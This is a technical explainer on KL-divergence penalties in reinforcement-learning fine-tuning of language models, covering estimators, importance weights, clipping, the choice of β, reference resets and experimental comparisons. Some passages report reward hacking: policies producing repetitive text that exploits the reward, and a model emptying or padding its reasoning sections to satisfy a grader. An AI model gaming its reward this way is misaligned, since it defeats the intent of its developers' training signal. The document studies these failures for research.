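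| Estimate in the loss | No weight | Weight held constant | Weight differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.400 | 0 | +0.198 |
| k2 | +0.754 | +0.198 | +0.097 |
| k3 | +1.822 | +0.400 | +0.198 |

Holding the weight constant with a stop-gradient corrects only for stale samples. It restores the on-policy gradients, so k1 again has no effect and k3 again gives the gradient of the forward KL. Differentiating the weight corrects k1 and k3 but makes k2's gradient wrong, because k2's average isn't the KL divergence. A developer who switches between estimates therefore also has to change how the code treats the weight.

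The weight w matters even when it equals 1. On-policy, differentiating the product of w and k3 gives 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198, while differentiating k3 alone gives 0.400. Code that omits w because the samples are fresh therefore changes the penalty from the reverse KL to the forward KL. Writing the weight as π/sg(π) avoids this, because that expression has a value of 1 and a gradient of ∇log π.

The correction also shrinks k3's largest coefficients. Suppose a token has a probability of 10% under the reference, 1% under the model that sampled it and 0.1% under the current policy. Plain k3 gives it a coefficient of −99. The weighted version gives 0.1 · (−4.6) = −0.46, which is over 200 times smaller. DeepSeek attributes noisy updates that build up and degrade the model's text to these unbounded coefficients, and says the correction helps training converge stably. Its report doesn't compare runs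 with and without the correction to show the size of the effect.

### One weight per token or one per response

DeepSeek calls the resulting gradient unbiased, but this is true only of the choice at a single position, given the earlier text. The older policy also wrote that earlier text, and might have been more or less likely to do so than the current policy. The gradient's weights don't correct for this difference because they are ratios for individual tokens.

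The weights also don't restore the effect on later tokens. In the example with C and D, the first token's log-ratio is zero, so w · k3 has no gradient there, even though divergence follows D. Yao and colleagues stress that the two faults are independent, since weighting can't supply the missing terms for later tokens and adding those terms doesn't correct for out-of-date samples.

An exact correction for both would use the log-ratio and the importance weight of the whole response. That weight is the product of the token weights, and *A Comedy of Estimators* warns that it has high variance for long responses. Suppose the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a token's probability typically changes by about 5%. Over 1,000 tokens, the response weights average 1 but have a standard deviation of about 3.3. A few responses then dominate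 the batch, which carries about as much information as a fresh batch 8% of its size. If the typical change is 10%, the equivalent fresh batch is less than 0.01% of the size.

According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, practical implementations that put the penalty in the reward combine response-level penalties with token-level weights. This combination includes the log-ratios of later tokens and corrects for each token having been sampled from an out-of-date policy, but not for the surrounding text having been sampled from that policy too. It is a reasonable compromise when the two policies are close, but becomes less accurate as the policy generating the samples falls further behind the one being trained.

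Liu and colleagues suggest calculating one weight for the whole response and clipping it, because clipping each token separately can be too conservative. This bounds the noise, but under the same assumption of 5% changes, only about 8% of responses would have weights within PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

### How clipping can switch the penalty off

PPO maximizes the smaller of w · A and clip(w) · A, where A is the advantage and clip(w) limits the weight w to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, a token has no gradient if its advantage is positive and its weight is above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and its weight is below 0.8, because the smaller value is then a constant.

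When the KL penalty is part of the advantage, clipping removes its gradient along with the reward's. This is mostly harmless, because if the penalty outweighs the reward on a token whose probability ratio has passed 1.2, the advantage is negative and the gradient remains active, so the update can still lower the token's probability.

Clipping the penalty separately is riskier. Liu and colleagues propose an objective that subtracts β times the smaller of w · c and clip(w) · c, where c is the penalty's coefficient. Taking the smaller value suits a quantity that training should increase, but training should decrease the penalty. If w has risen above 1.2 for an overused token, c is positive and the smaller value is the constant 1.2 · c, so the penalty stops correcting the token when correction is still needed. The same happens when w has fallen below 0.8 for a neglected token.

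In the stale two-token example, A's weight is 1.8 and B's is 0.2. Both tokens lose their gradients, so the penalty's pull is zero instead of 0.198. Taking the larger of the two values restores the full 0.198. This is the same as treating −β · c as an advantage and applying PPO's ordinary rule.

Zhang and colleagues put the penalty inside the advantage but add a second limit, dual clipping. When the advantage is negative, the loss stops growing once w exceeds a fixed bound, so one huge weight cannot dominate an update. But if the code holds the advantage constant, dual clipping also stops the penalty from lowering the probability of a token that has become much more likely since the model sampled it.

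Capping the importance weight shrinks the gradient instead of removing it. *LlamaRL* uses such a cap and notes that raising it reduces bias but increases variance. With a cap of 1.2 in the two-token example, the correct penalty would keep a gradient of 0.180, or 91% of its true value.

DeepSeek leaves the KL term outside the clipping. It also drops the reward term for an entire response if the advantage is negative and the average of log(π_old/π) over the response's tokens exceeds a threshold. It takes π_old from the software that generated the response, so this test detects software mismatches as well as old weights. The KL penalty still applies to these responses and to every clipped token, so it can pull the policy back toward the reference where the reward no longer has influence. However, the penalty's weight has no upper limit, so the penalty on a token that has become ten times as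 likely since the model sampled it counts ten times as much.

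## Choosing the strength of the penalty

Even a penalty with an exact gradient doesn't limit how far the policy moves. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence, so moving further improves the objective as long as the next nat adds more than β to the reward. For a given β, how far the policy moves depends on the reward, the question and the length of training. Developers who want a particular divergence have to reach it in other ways. Many who train models to reason now leave the penalty out.

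### The policy that the penalty aims for

The best policy for a given β is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. When this replaces R in the objective, the reference cancels:

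E[R] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Z is the same for every policy, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*. Any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) therefore treats this kind of training as matching a target distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives it a Bayesian reading, in which the reference is the prior and exp(R/β) serves as the evidence.

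Only the ratio R/β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β that works with one reward model may therefore be far too weak or too strong with another. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference's text, but still used different values of β for different tasks, 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

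### A grader that passes or fails

The effect of β is easiest to see when the grader gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to all others. If the reference succeeds with probability A, Dymetman's formulas give the optimal policy's success rate p and its divergence from the reference:

p = A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β))

KL(π*‖π_ref) = p · log(p/A) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − A))

The table applies them to a question that the reference answers correctly 10% of the time.

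| β | Optimal success rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.3 | 76% | 1.21 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats |
| 0.01 | almost exactly 100% | 2.30 nats |

Lowering β below 0.1 hardly changes the optimal policy, because there is almost no reward left to gain. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy becomes the reference with its wrong answers removed. Each correct answer is then 1/A times as likely as under the reference, so its log-ratio is −log A, or 2.30 nats here. The optimal policy's divergence on this question cannot exceed that value, however small β is.

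A trained policy's divergence can go well past the ceiling. If the policy always gives the same correct response, and the reference would write that exact text once in 10²⁰ attempts, the success rate is 100% but the divergence is 46 nats, 44 more than necessary. At β = 0.001, those 44 nats reduce the reward by only 0.044, so a weak penalty does little to prevent them.

If the reward has no maximum, the divergence has no such ceiling. Suppose the scores of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy then raises the average score by 1/β, and its divergence from the reference is 1/(2β²). That is 0.5 nats at β = 1, 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 5,000 nats at β = 0.01. A real reward model's scores do have a maximum, since there are finitely many responses of limited length. But the highest-scoring response may be strange text that the reference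 would almost never produce, and the ceiling is then minus the logarithm of that text's probability under the reference.

The same price also buys very different amounts of progress on different questions. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy succeeds 94% of the time where the reference succeeds 10% of the time, but only 60% of the time where the reference succeeds 1% of the time and 13% where it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate p instead and deriving the coefficient from it:

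β = 1 / ( log(p/(1 − p)) + log((1 − A)/A) )

A target success rate of 90% requires β = 0.455 if the reference succeeds half the time and β = 0.228 if it succeeds 10% of the time. The developer can estimate the reference's success rate, A, by grading a batch of its answers. This estimate takes very many samples for questions that the reference almost never gets right.

These are the end points of training, and real runs often stop earlier. Ziegler and colleagues found that their policies were still well short of the optimum after two million sampled continuations, and that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences.

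### Steering toward a chosen divergence

To make their runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues let the code adjust β during training. It measures the current divergence, compares it with a target and updates the coefficient:

error = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 10.5, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. A single noisy measurement therefore can't change β by more than 2%, but the controller is slow, since doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description.

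A policy that changes quickly can overshoot before β adjusts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with an adaptive coefficient starting at 0.05 began to lose reward partway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. Without the penalty, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence.

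The controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, which lets the policy move further from the reference. It therefore pushes the divergence up toward the target as well as limiting it. For the question that the reference answers correctly 10% of the time, a target of 1.21 nats would lead to β = 0.3. A target of 3 nats is above the ceiling, so no value of β produces it at the optimum, and the controller would keep lowering β until the penalty had practically vanished.

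Adjusting β to control the divergence works only if a higher β pulls the policy back toward the reference. With k1 in the loss, raising β only adds noise to the gradient. With k3 in the reward, raising β can push the policy further away, which increases the measured divergence and makes the controller raise β again. If GRPO's normalization has cancelled β in groups with equal scores, the controller has no effect on those groups. If β keeps rising and the divergence doesn't fall, that is a reason to check the penalty's gradient.

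Stopping at a KL budget doesn't depend on the gradient. The developer ends the run when the divergence reaches a set value, or keeps the last checkpoint below it. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combined a budget with adaptive control. It tried starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended above a divergence of 20. In its authors' experience, higher divergences came with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

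A KL budget requires an accurate measurement of the divergence, and it limits only the average across prompts. A policy that has moved 100 nats on 5% of prompts and about 5 nats on the rest has an average divergence of about 10 nats. A budget chosen for short responses also doesn't carry over to long ones, because 20 nats is a large change over 24 tokens but only 0.01 nats per token over 2,000.

Other developers vary β by task. DeepSeek reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that in some, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none can work better. DeepSeek-V3.2 learned reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation in one stage of training, with rule-based rewards for the first two and a generative reward model for the third. A single coefficient would have applied the same penalty strength to rewards with very different flaws. *APO* (2025), a method for models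 that handle both images and text, adjusts the penalty for each question according to how difficult it currently is for the policy. According to the paper, the ordinary penalty holds the policy back even on rare correct answers to very hard questions, where there is most to learn.

### Moving the reference

Long training runs sometimes replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, as DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL did. This resets the divergence to zero, and the penalty then acts on the distance from the new reference.

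If each round of training reaches its optimum, the effect is easy to calculate. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(R/β), and the second multiplies the result by exp(R/β) again. After i rounds,

π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(i · R(y)/β)

which is the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of β/i. The table follows the question with a 10% success rate through five rounds at β = 1.

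| Round | Success rate | KL from latest reference | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 nats | 0.41 nats |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 nats | 1.00 nats |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 nats | 1.58 nats |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 nats | 1.96 nats |

The divergence in the training log never exceeds 0.12 nats and is falling by the end, but the policy has moved almost 2 nats from the original model. If the reward has no maximum, this drift could keep growing for as long as the resets continue. Measuring it requires keeping a copy of the original model and calculating the policy's divergence from that copy separately.

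Resets still differ from lowering β, because real training doesn't reach the optimum in each round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two by training with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/i in round i. This did better than a constant β but worse than resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous round, whereas a weaker pull toward the original model does not.

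*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes the use of resets in training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The researchers trained the model in eight successive runs with β = 0.0001 and k3 in the loss. When scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's stored state. Near the end of the first run, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, then recovered after a reset. The researchers argue that a fixed reference eventually penalizes useful changes and makes the updates smaller. The effect of the new reference is unclear, because clearing the optimizer could have restored stability by itself, and some of the later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of responses per question.

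Some developers use a moving reference only to limit how fast the policy changes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, which can teach a model to stop early and forget how to reason. The paper replaces the reference with the current policy after a fixed number of steps, so the policy can change a lot over training, but only gradually.

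### Training without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used variant of GRPO, dropped the KL term. It argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without taking it far from its starting point, but that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from it, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, argues that the penalty serves to keep the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and that this is unnecessary when a rule checks the final answer, because the rule's accuracy doesn't depend on training data. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

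The second argument is stronger, but it covers only one of the penalty's purposes. A rule can check the final answer exactly and still reward bad text. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model learned to leave its reasoning section empty and give only an answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded its responses with more empty sections. The penalty can also preserve abilities that the rule doesn't test. *APO* found that training without the penalty improved reasoning faster but lowered scores on general benchmarks.

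Several teams found that they needed the penalty. In the visual-spatial study, training easily collapsed without it, and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Scaling Up RL* kept the penalty at the same strength because it helped stop the policy's output from becoming too predictable early in training. The paper suggests that dropping the penalty suits models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own model could already reason coherently, so training without the penalty could do it more harm.

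It is surprising that a β as small as 0.0001 matters, since a response could move 100 nats from the reference and lose only 0.01 in reward. The form of the penalty may explain why it does. When k3 is in the loss, as in NVIDIA's runs, its gradient has a coefficient of about −10,000 on a token that the policy makes 10,000 times less likely than the reference does. Multiplied by β, this is −1, which is as large in magnitude as a typical advantage. The penalty would then have almost no effect on a token until the policy had nearly eliminated it, and a strong effect after that. Neither study tested this conjecture.

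By 2026, it had become common to train reasoning models and agents without the penalty, as in the GLM-5, Kimi and TMax recipes. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026, from the game company KRAFTON and the University of Wisconsin–Madison) also omits it by default, for the reason *DAPO* gives.

Their experiments show that such a recipe depends on clipping to restrain the policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target number. GRPO was stable with two updates per batch, but with one it improved at first, then collapsed and moved far from the reference. PPO's clipping acts only when the importance weight differs from 1, and with a single on-policy update the weight is always 1, so nothing restrained the policy. Adding a small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse, although a sufficiently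 strong one did stabilize a related method that has neither importance weights nor clipping. The researchers' remedy is to ignore responses to which the policy already gives an average token probability above about 0.86.

### When the optimum itself lacks variety

A policy can lose variety even if the penalty is correct and training works perfectly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the fault often lies in the objective. Their main tool is the optimal policy's preference between two responses, in which Z cancels:

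log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

Suppose the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Reward models rarely give two good responses exactly the same score, so when β is small, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on one response.

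If two correct methods earn the same reward, β doesn't affect their relative frequency under the optimal policy. When the reference uses one method 99 times as often as the other, so does the optimal policy, and lowering β can't make the rarer method relatively more common. The same is true with a forward-KL penalty.

When one response has a higher reward and another is more likely under the reference, β determines which one the trained policy favors. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the two best responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. By the formula, they should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. Consistent with this, the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

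This contradicts a common reading of the mathematics. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every output the reference can produce. The proof is correct, but that probability can be as small as one in 10⁴³. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

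With a pass/fail grader, the optimum keeps the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers. It is therefore about as varied as the reference's own correct answers, so the word "collapse" overstates the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward response to have a high probability, so they count the optimum as lacking variety if those relative probabilities are uneven.

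Dymetman shows that a trained policy can be far less varied than this optimum. In a toy problem with three tokens and sequences of length three, the grader accepts the nine of 27 sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't represent this rule exactly, but it can pass easily by repeating a single token. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. Even a policy able to represent the optimum collapsed when β was small, because the reward dominated the early updates.

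Dymetman calculated every gradient exactly by listing all 27 sequences, so estimator error did not affect the results. A faulty estimator changes the policy that training moves toward for a given objective. Replacing k3 with k2 would correct that fault, but it would not add variety to an optimum with one dominant answer, or help a model that can't represent a varied optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Among responses that score above a threshold, their method picks one that the reference finds likely, z, and gives every other response y the reward

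R(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The bonus exactly offsets the reference's preference, so all the good responses are equally likely under the new optimum. For the method that the reference uses 99 times less often, the bonus is 4.6 · β. In tests on language models and on models that design molecules, adding the bonus increased both variety and quality.

The offset has a drawback when the grader is unreliable. Above the threshold, the reference's probabilities cancel out of the objective, and the rest of the penalty only rewards variety. If the grader wrongly gives strange text a high score, the new optimum makes that text as likely as a good answer. The ordinary penalty would have made it less likely, because it is improbable under the reference.

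## Experiments comparing the versions of the penalty

The derivations give the average direction of each penalty, but only training runs can show how much the differences matter for a language model. Across four studies, k1 in the loss never worked as a penalty, and k3 in the reward often made training collapse. k3 in the loss restrains the policy, and at small divergences it gives about the same trade-off between reward and drift as the correct gradient, but it made little progress in the one test that began with two very different models.

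The experiments in Tang and Munos, Liu and colleagues, and *A Comedy of Estimators* trained ordinary language models, mostly on mathematics. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared k1, k2 and k3 on a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked response and fills in the tokens over many passes. In the table, MATH is a set of competition problems with 7,500 training questions, and Countdown asks the model to combine given numbers into a target number.

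| Experiment | Policy | Task | β | Updates | Drift measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Munos, with a reward | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.001 in the main comparison | Not stated | Reverse KL of whole responses |
| Tang and Munos, distillation | Llama 3.1 8B | Matching a 70B model on MATH prompts | No reward | Not stated | Reverse KL of whole responses |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B | Mathematics | 0.5 for the 1.5B model | About 200 | Log-probability gap from the reference |
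| *A Comedy of Estimators*, on-policy | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 0.05 to 1 | 250 | Forward KL, for Qwen and two versions only |
| *A Comedy of Estimators*, reward plus loss | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 0.1 | 150 | None, only accuracy |
| *A Comedy of Estimators*, asynchronous | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MATH, Countdown | 0.005 | Up to 350 | None, only accuracy |
| Ou and colleagues | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 4×4 Sudoku | Not stated | 10,000 steps in the main run | Each run's own KL estimate |

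### k1 in the loss

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with GRPO on 7,300 problems, rewarding the format and correctness of its answers. They used each batch of 256 responses for a single update, so the samples were on-policy. With k1 in the loss, the curves for reward, accuracy, response length and drift were almost the same as without a penalty. In both runs, the gap between the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities grew to about 0.01, but it stayed below 0.001 with k2 or k3 in the loss. If the gap is an average per token, then over a 1,000-token response it adds up to about 10 nats with k1 or no penalty, and less than 1 nat with k2 or k3.

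The two runs with the 7B model started out alike, but late in training the one with k1 suddenly moved much further from the reference than the one without a penalty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that k1 adds to the gradient, which can occasionally produce a very large step. The paper appears to show only one run for each setting, so it is hard to say how often this would happen.

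Tang and Munos plotted the training reward against the reverse KL, which shows how much reward a policy gains for a given amount of drift. A stronger penalty normally improves this trade-off. The version with k1 in the loss had the worst trade-off, whatever the value of β.

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 in its on-policy runs. Where training with k1 in the loss remained stable, accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. Qwen became unstable at β = 1 and at either 0.3 (according to the text) or 0.1 (according to a figure caption). Llama became unstable at every value except 0.1. If k1 were simply too strong a penalty, β = 0.05 should have been the safest setting. The irregular pattern looks more like noise, and Llama seems more sensitive to it than Qwen.

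β still matters because it sets the size of the noise. At β = 1, putting k1 in the loss shifts every advantage by 1, the largest possible advantage in these runs.

When the researchers took four updates from each batch instead of one, so that the later updates used out-of-date samples, training with k1 in the loss collapsed at every β, even for Qwen. This fits the derivation for such samples, in which k1 no longer averages to zero but lowers the probability of whatever text is in the batch.

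Ou and colleagues took eight updates per batch. With k1 in the loss, the reward rose at first, fluctuated wildly and then fell to zero midway through training, while the recorded KL estimate dropped far below zero. A penalty that makes the sampled text steadily less likely would produce a negative log-ratio like this. But a diffusion model doesn't supply exact probabilities for its responses, so the KL estimate was approximate, and its average could be negative for that reason too.

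k1 in the loss was therefore harmless in a small model trained on fresh samples, and did more damage as the samples became staler. None of the runs found any benefit that would justify the risk.

### k3 in the reward

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, training with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at all four values of β, in both Qwen and Llama. The experiments measured the damage to accuracy but not how far the policies had drifted from the reference.

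A single token that is much less likely under the policy than under the reference can explain a collapse. Suppose the policy samples a token that is 100 times as likely under the reference. The value of k3 on this token is 100 − 1 − ln 100 ≈ 94.4, so at β = 0.05 the penalty subtracts 4.7 from the response's reward, while a correct answer adds only 1. Training then makes the token even less likely, so the penalty is larger the next time the policy samples it.

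A smaller β weakens this feedback. At β = 0.01, the penalty for the same token would be 0.94, slightly less than the reward for a correct answer. This may be why k3 in the reward did not cause a collapse in the 2023 LoRA trial, which used β = 0.02 and trained only a small number of added weights.

Yao and colleagues also compared k1 and k3 in their FRPO method, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. FRPO treats the penalty as a constant and places it inside the advantage, so k3 acts much as it does in the reward. k1 worked better, and they made it the default. They attribute this to k3 never being negative, which makes its sum over the later tokens always act as a penalty.

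k1 in the reward was stable in *A Comedy of Estimators*, whose on-policy runs did not divide by the group's standard deviation. That division can cancel β, which probably explains the collapses that Yao and colleagues saw with the penalty inside GRPO's normalized reward.

### k3 in the loss when the models are close

Tang and Munos started the 8B Llama model at its reference and rewarded answers that matched the correct string. k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves of training reward against reverse KL at β = 0.001, and generally at other values of β too.

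They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered. In the two-token example, the reverse and forward KL are both about 0.0008 nats when the policy's probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the reverse KL is about 0.37 nats and the forward KL is about 0.51.

Another possibility is that both penalties were too weak to do anything, since β was as low as 0.001. But k1 in the loss, which does nothing on average, gave a worse trade-off, so the other two must have had some effect. Tang and Munos caution that their result may not carry over to long training runs, where the policy can move much further.

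Liu and colleagues seem to have found something different. When they compared k2 and k3 in the loss at the same β, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference in both model sizes. With the 1.5B model, k2 also made rewards and response lengths less variable. With the 7B model, k3 led to shorter and more variable responses, but to higher reward and accuracy in the early and middle parts of training.

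The two findings are compatible. If k3 is the weaker penalty at a given β, its policy moves further from the reference and earns more reward, which can put it at a later point on the same curve of reward against KL. That curve shows how much KL accompanies each gain in reward, but not how far the policy will move at a given β. A developer who replaces k3 with k2 may therefore see less drift and less reward, and could get a similar result from k3 by raising β, provided the policy stays near the reference.

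The difference between k2 and k3 was also small compared with the effect of having either. Both kept the log-probability gap to at most a tenth of what it was without a penalty. Their coefficients should nearly agree close to the reference, but k3 is noticeably weaker than k2 on a token whose probability has risen a lot. A few such tokens could account for the difference even when the average gap is only 0.001, because that average can come from one token that has moved a lot or from a thousand that have each moved slightly.

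### k3 in the loss when the models are far apart

To test larger divergences, Tang and Munos trained an 8B Llama model to match a 70B one. The smaller model wrote responses to MATH prompts, and the only objective was to reduce its reverse KL from the larger model. The larger model, called the teacher in this kind of distillation, takes the place of the reference.

The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, even when the loss treated each token separately. Putting k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. Including each token's effect on the rest of the response reduced the divergence faster than the best per-token loss did.

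k3 probably stalls because its coefficient levels off at 1 on overused tokens. A student often writes tokens that its teacher finds very unlikely. When most of the sampled tokens are like this, k3 in the loss treats them all almost alike, just as k1 in the loss does, and so has little effect on average. The rest of k3's pull comes from rare tokens with very large coefficients, and the experiment used only four samples per gradient estimate.

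The test measured the reverse KL, which the correct gradient minimizes. It doesn't show whether k3 in the loss did more than the correct gradient to lower the forward KL, which is closer to what k3 reduces. For a developer who wants to limit the reverse KL, the result is still the clearest evidence that the choice of gradient matters in a real language model.

The distillation experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning, because distillation starts with a large divergence and tries to remove it, while in reinforcement learning the policy starts at its reference and the penalty only has to slow its movement away. A policy that never moves far may never reach the region where k3 stops working.

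### A diffusion language model

Diffusion models are a different kind of stress test for k3. They don't write from left to right, so their probability for a whole response isn't a simple product of token probabilities. Ou and colleagues replace the log-probability with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), an approximation that never exceeds the true value in expectation. The code estimates the ELBO by masking random parts of a response and checking how well the model predicts the missing tokens. The main experiments used two random maskings per estimate.

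The researchers replaced the log-ratio for the whole response with the difference between the policy's ELBO and the reference's. When they put each estimator in the loss, k2 gave stable training and the highest reward on Sudoku. With k3, the reward stayed low throughout. The k3 estimate and its gradient were mostly small but occasionally spiked to extreme values.

Such spikes are likely when the code applies k3 to a whole response, because k3 contains an exponential, and a few errors in the estimated ELBO can be enough to cause one. The code also capped the size of each update, so during a spike the penalty on one response would have made up almost the whole update, and the rewards would have had little effect. This could explain why the k3 run stagnated instead of diverging.

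The paper also tests the two estimators in diffu-GRPO, an existing method that handles each token separately. The table gives its accuracy on Sudoku at three response lengths, and that of the paper's own method, which works on the whole response.

| Method | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| diffu-GRPO with k3 | 26.7% | 24.1% | 15.9% |
| diffu-GRPO with k2 | 26.3% | 23.1% | 18.8% |
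| Whole-response method with k2 | 92.7% | 84.7% | 80.5% |

Replacing k3 with k2 made little difference when the code applied the penalty to each token. Ou and colleagues conclude that most of their improvement came from treating the response as a whole. The comparison also suggests that the danger of k3 depends on the size of the log-ratios, which are much larger for a response than for a token. But diffu-GRPO learned so little on this task that the benefit of a better penalty may not have been visible.

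The k2 penalty was useful here because it allowed training to remain stable while the policy changed, but it did not keep the policy near its reference. In the main Sudoku run, the reward jumped after about 2,500 steps, and the measured KL rose sharply at the same time. The policy had learned a way to solve the puzzles that took it away from the reference.

### Accuracy after training

*A Comedy of Estimators* compared the two versions that trained stably, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. It tested the models after 250 updates on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. The table gives the average relative advantage of k1 in the reward at β = 0.05.

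| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so an advantage of 19.06% would raise a score of 40% to about 48%. k1 in the reward was better for both models on both kinds of task, but Qwen gained more on unfamiliar subjects and Llama gained more on mathematics. The results therefore support using k1 in the reward, but they do not show that a correct penalty is especially good at preserving abilities outside the training task.

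The experiments also don't show that k1 in the reward kept the policy closer to its reference. The researchers measured the forward KL of whole responses for several Qwen checkpoints, on MATH and on the biology questions, and found it was lower with k3 in the loss. By this measure, the more accurate model, trained with k1 in the reward, had moved further. This is unsurprising because k3 in the loss minimizes a per-token version of the forward KL. The study did not report the reverse KL of the same runs.

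Raising β lowered accuracy with both versions, so part of the advantage of k1 in the reward could come from it restraining useful changes less than k3 in the loss does at the same β. The advantage persisted at β = 0.3 and 1, but the study did not test either version below β = 0.05, so it does not show whether k3 in the loss could reach the same accuracy with a weaker penalty.

The benchmark scores from Liu and colleagues show how much a strong penalty can lower performance. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

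| Version | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

The two penalties that worked removed a large part of the improvement, and k2, which kept the policy closest to the reference, scored slightly lower than k3. The penalty with the highest accuracy was k1 in the loss, which does nothing. This does not make it the best choice, because at β = 0.5 these runs mostly measure how much accuracy is lost by staying near a weak starting point.

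Before training, the 7B model scored 18.2% on ARC-Challenge, a general reasoning test of science questions that usually have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The 1.5B model scored only 3.5%. Scores this low suggest that the models often failed to give an answer in the required form. During training, the share of correctly formatted responses approached 100% without a penalty but stayed below about 80% with k2 or k3, so much of the behavior that the penalty preserved was probably this failure to follow the format.

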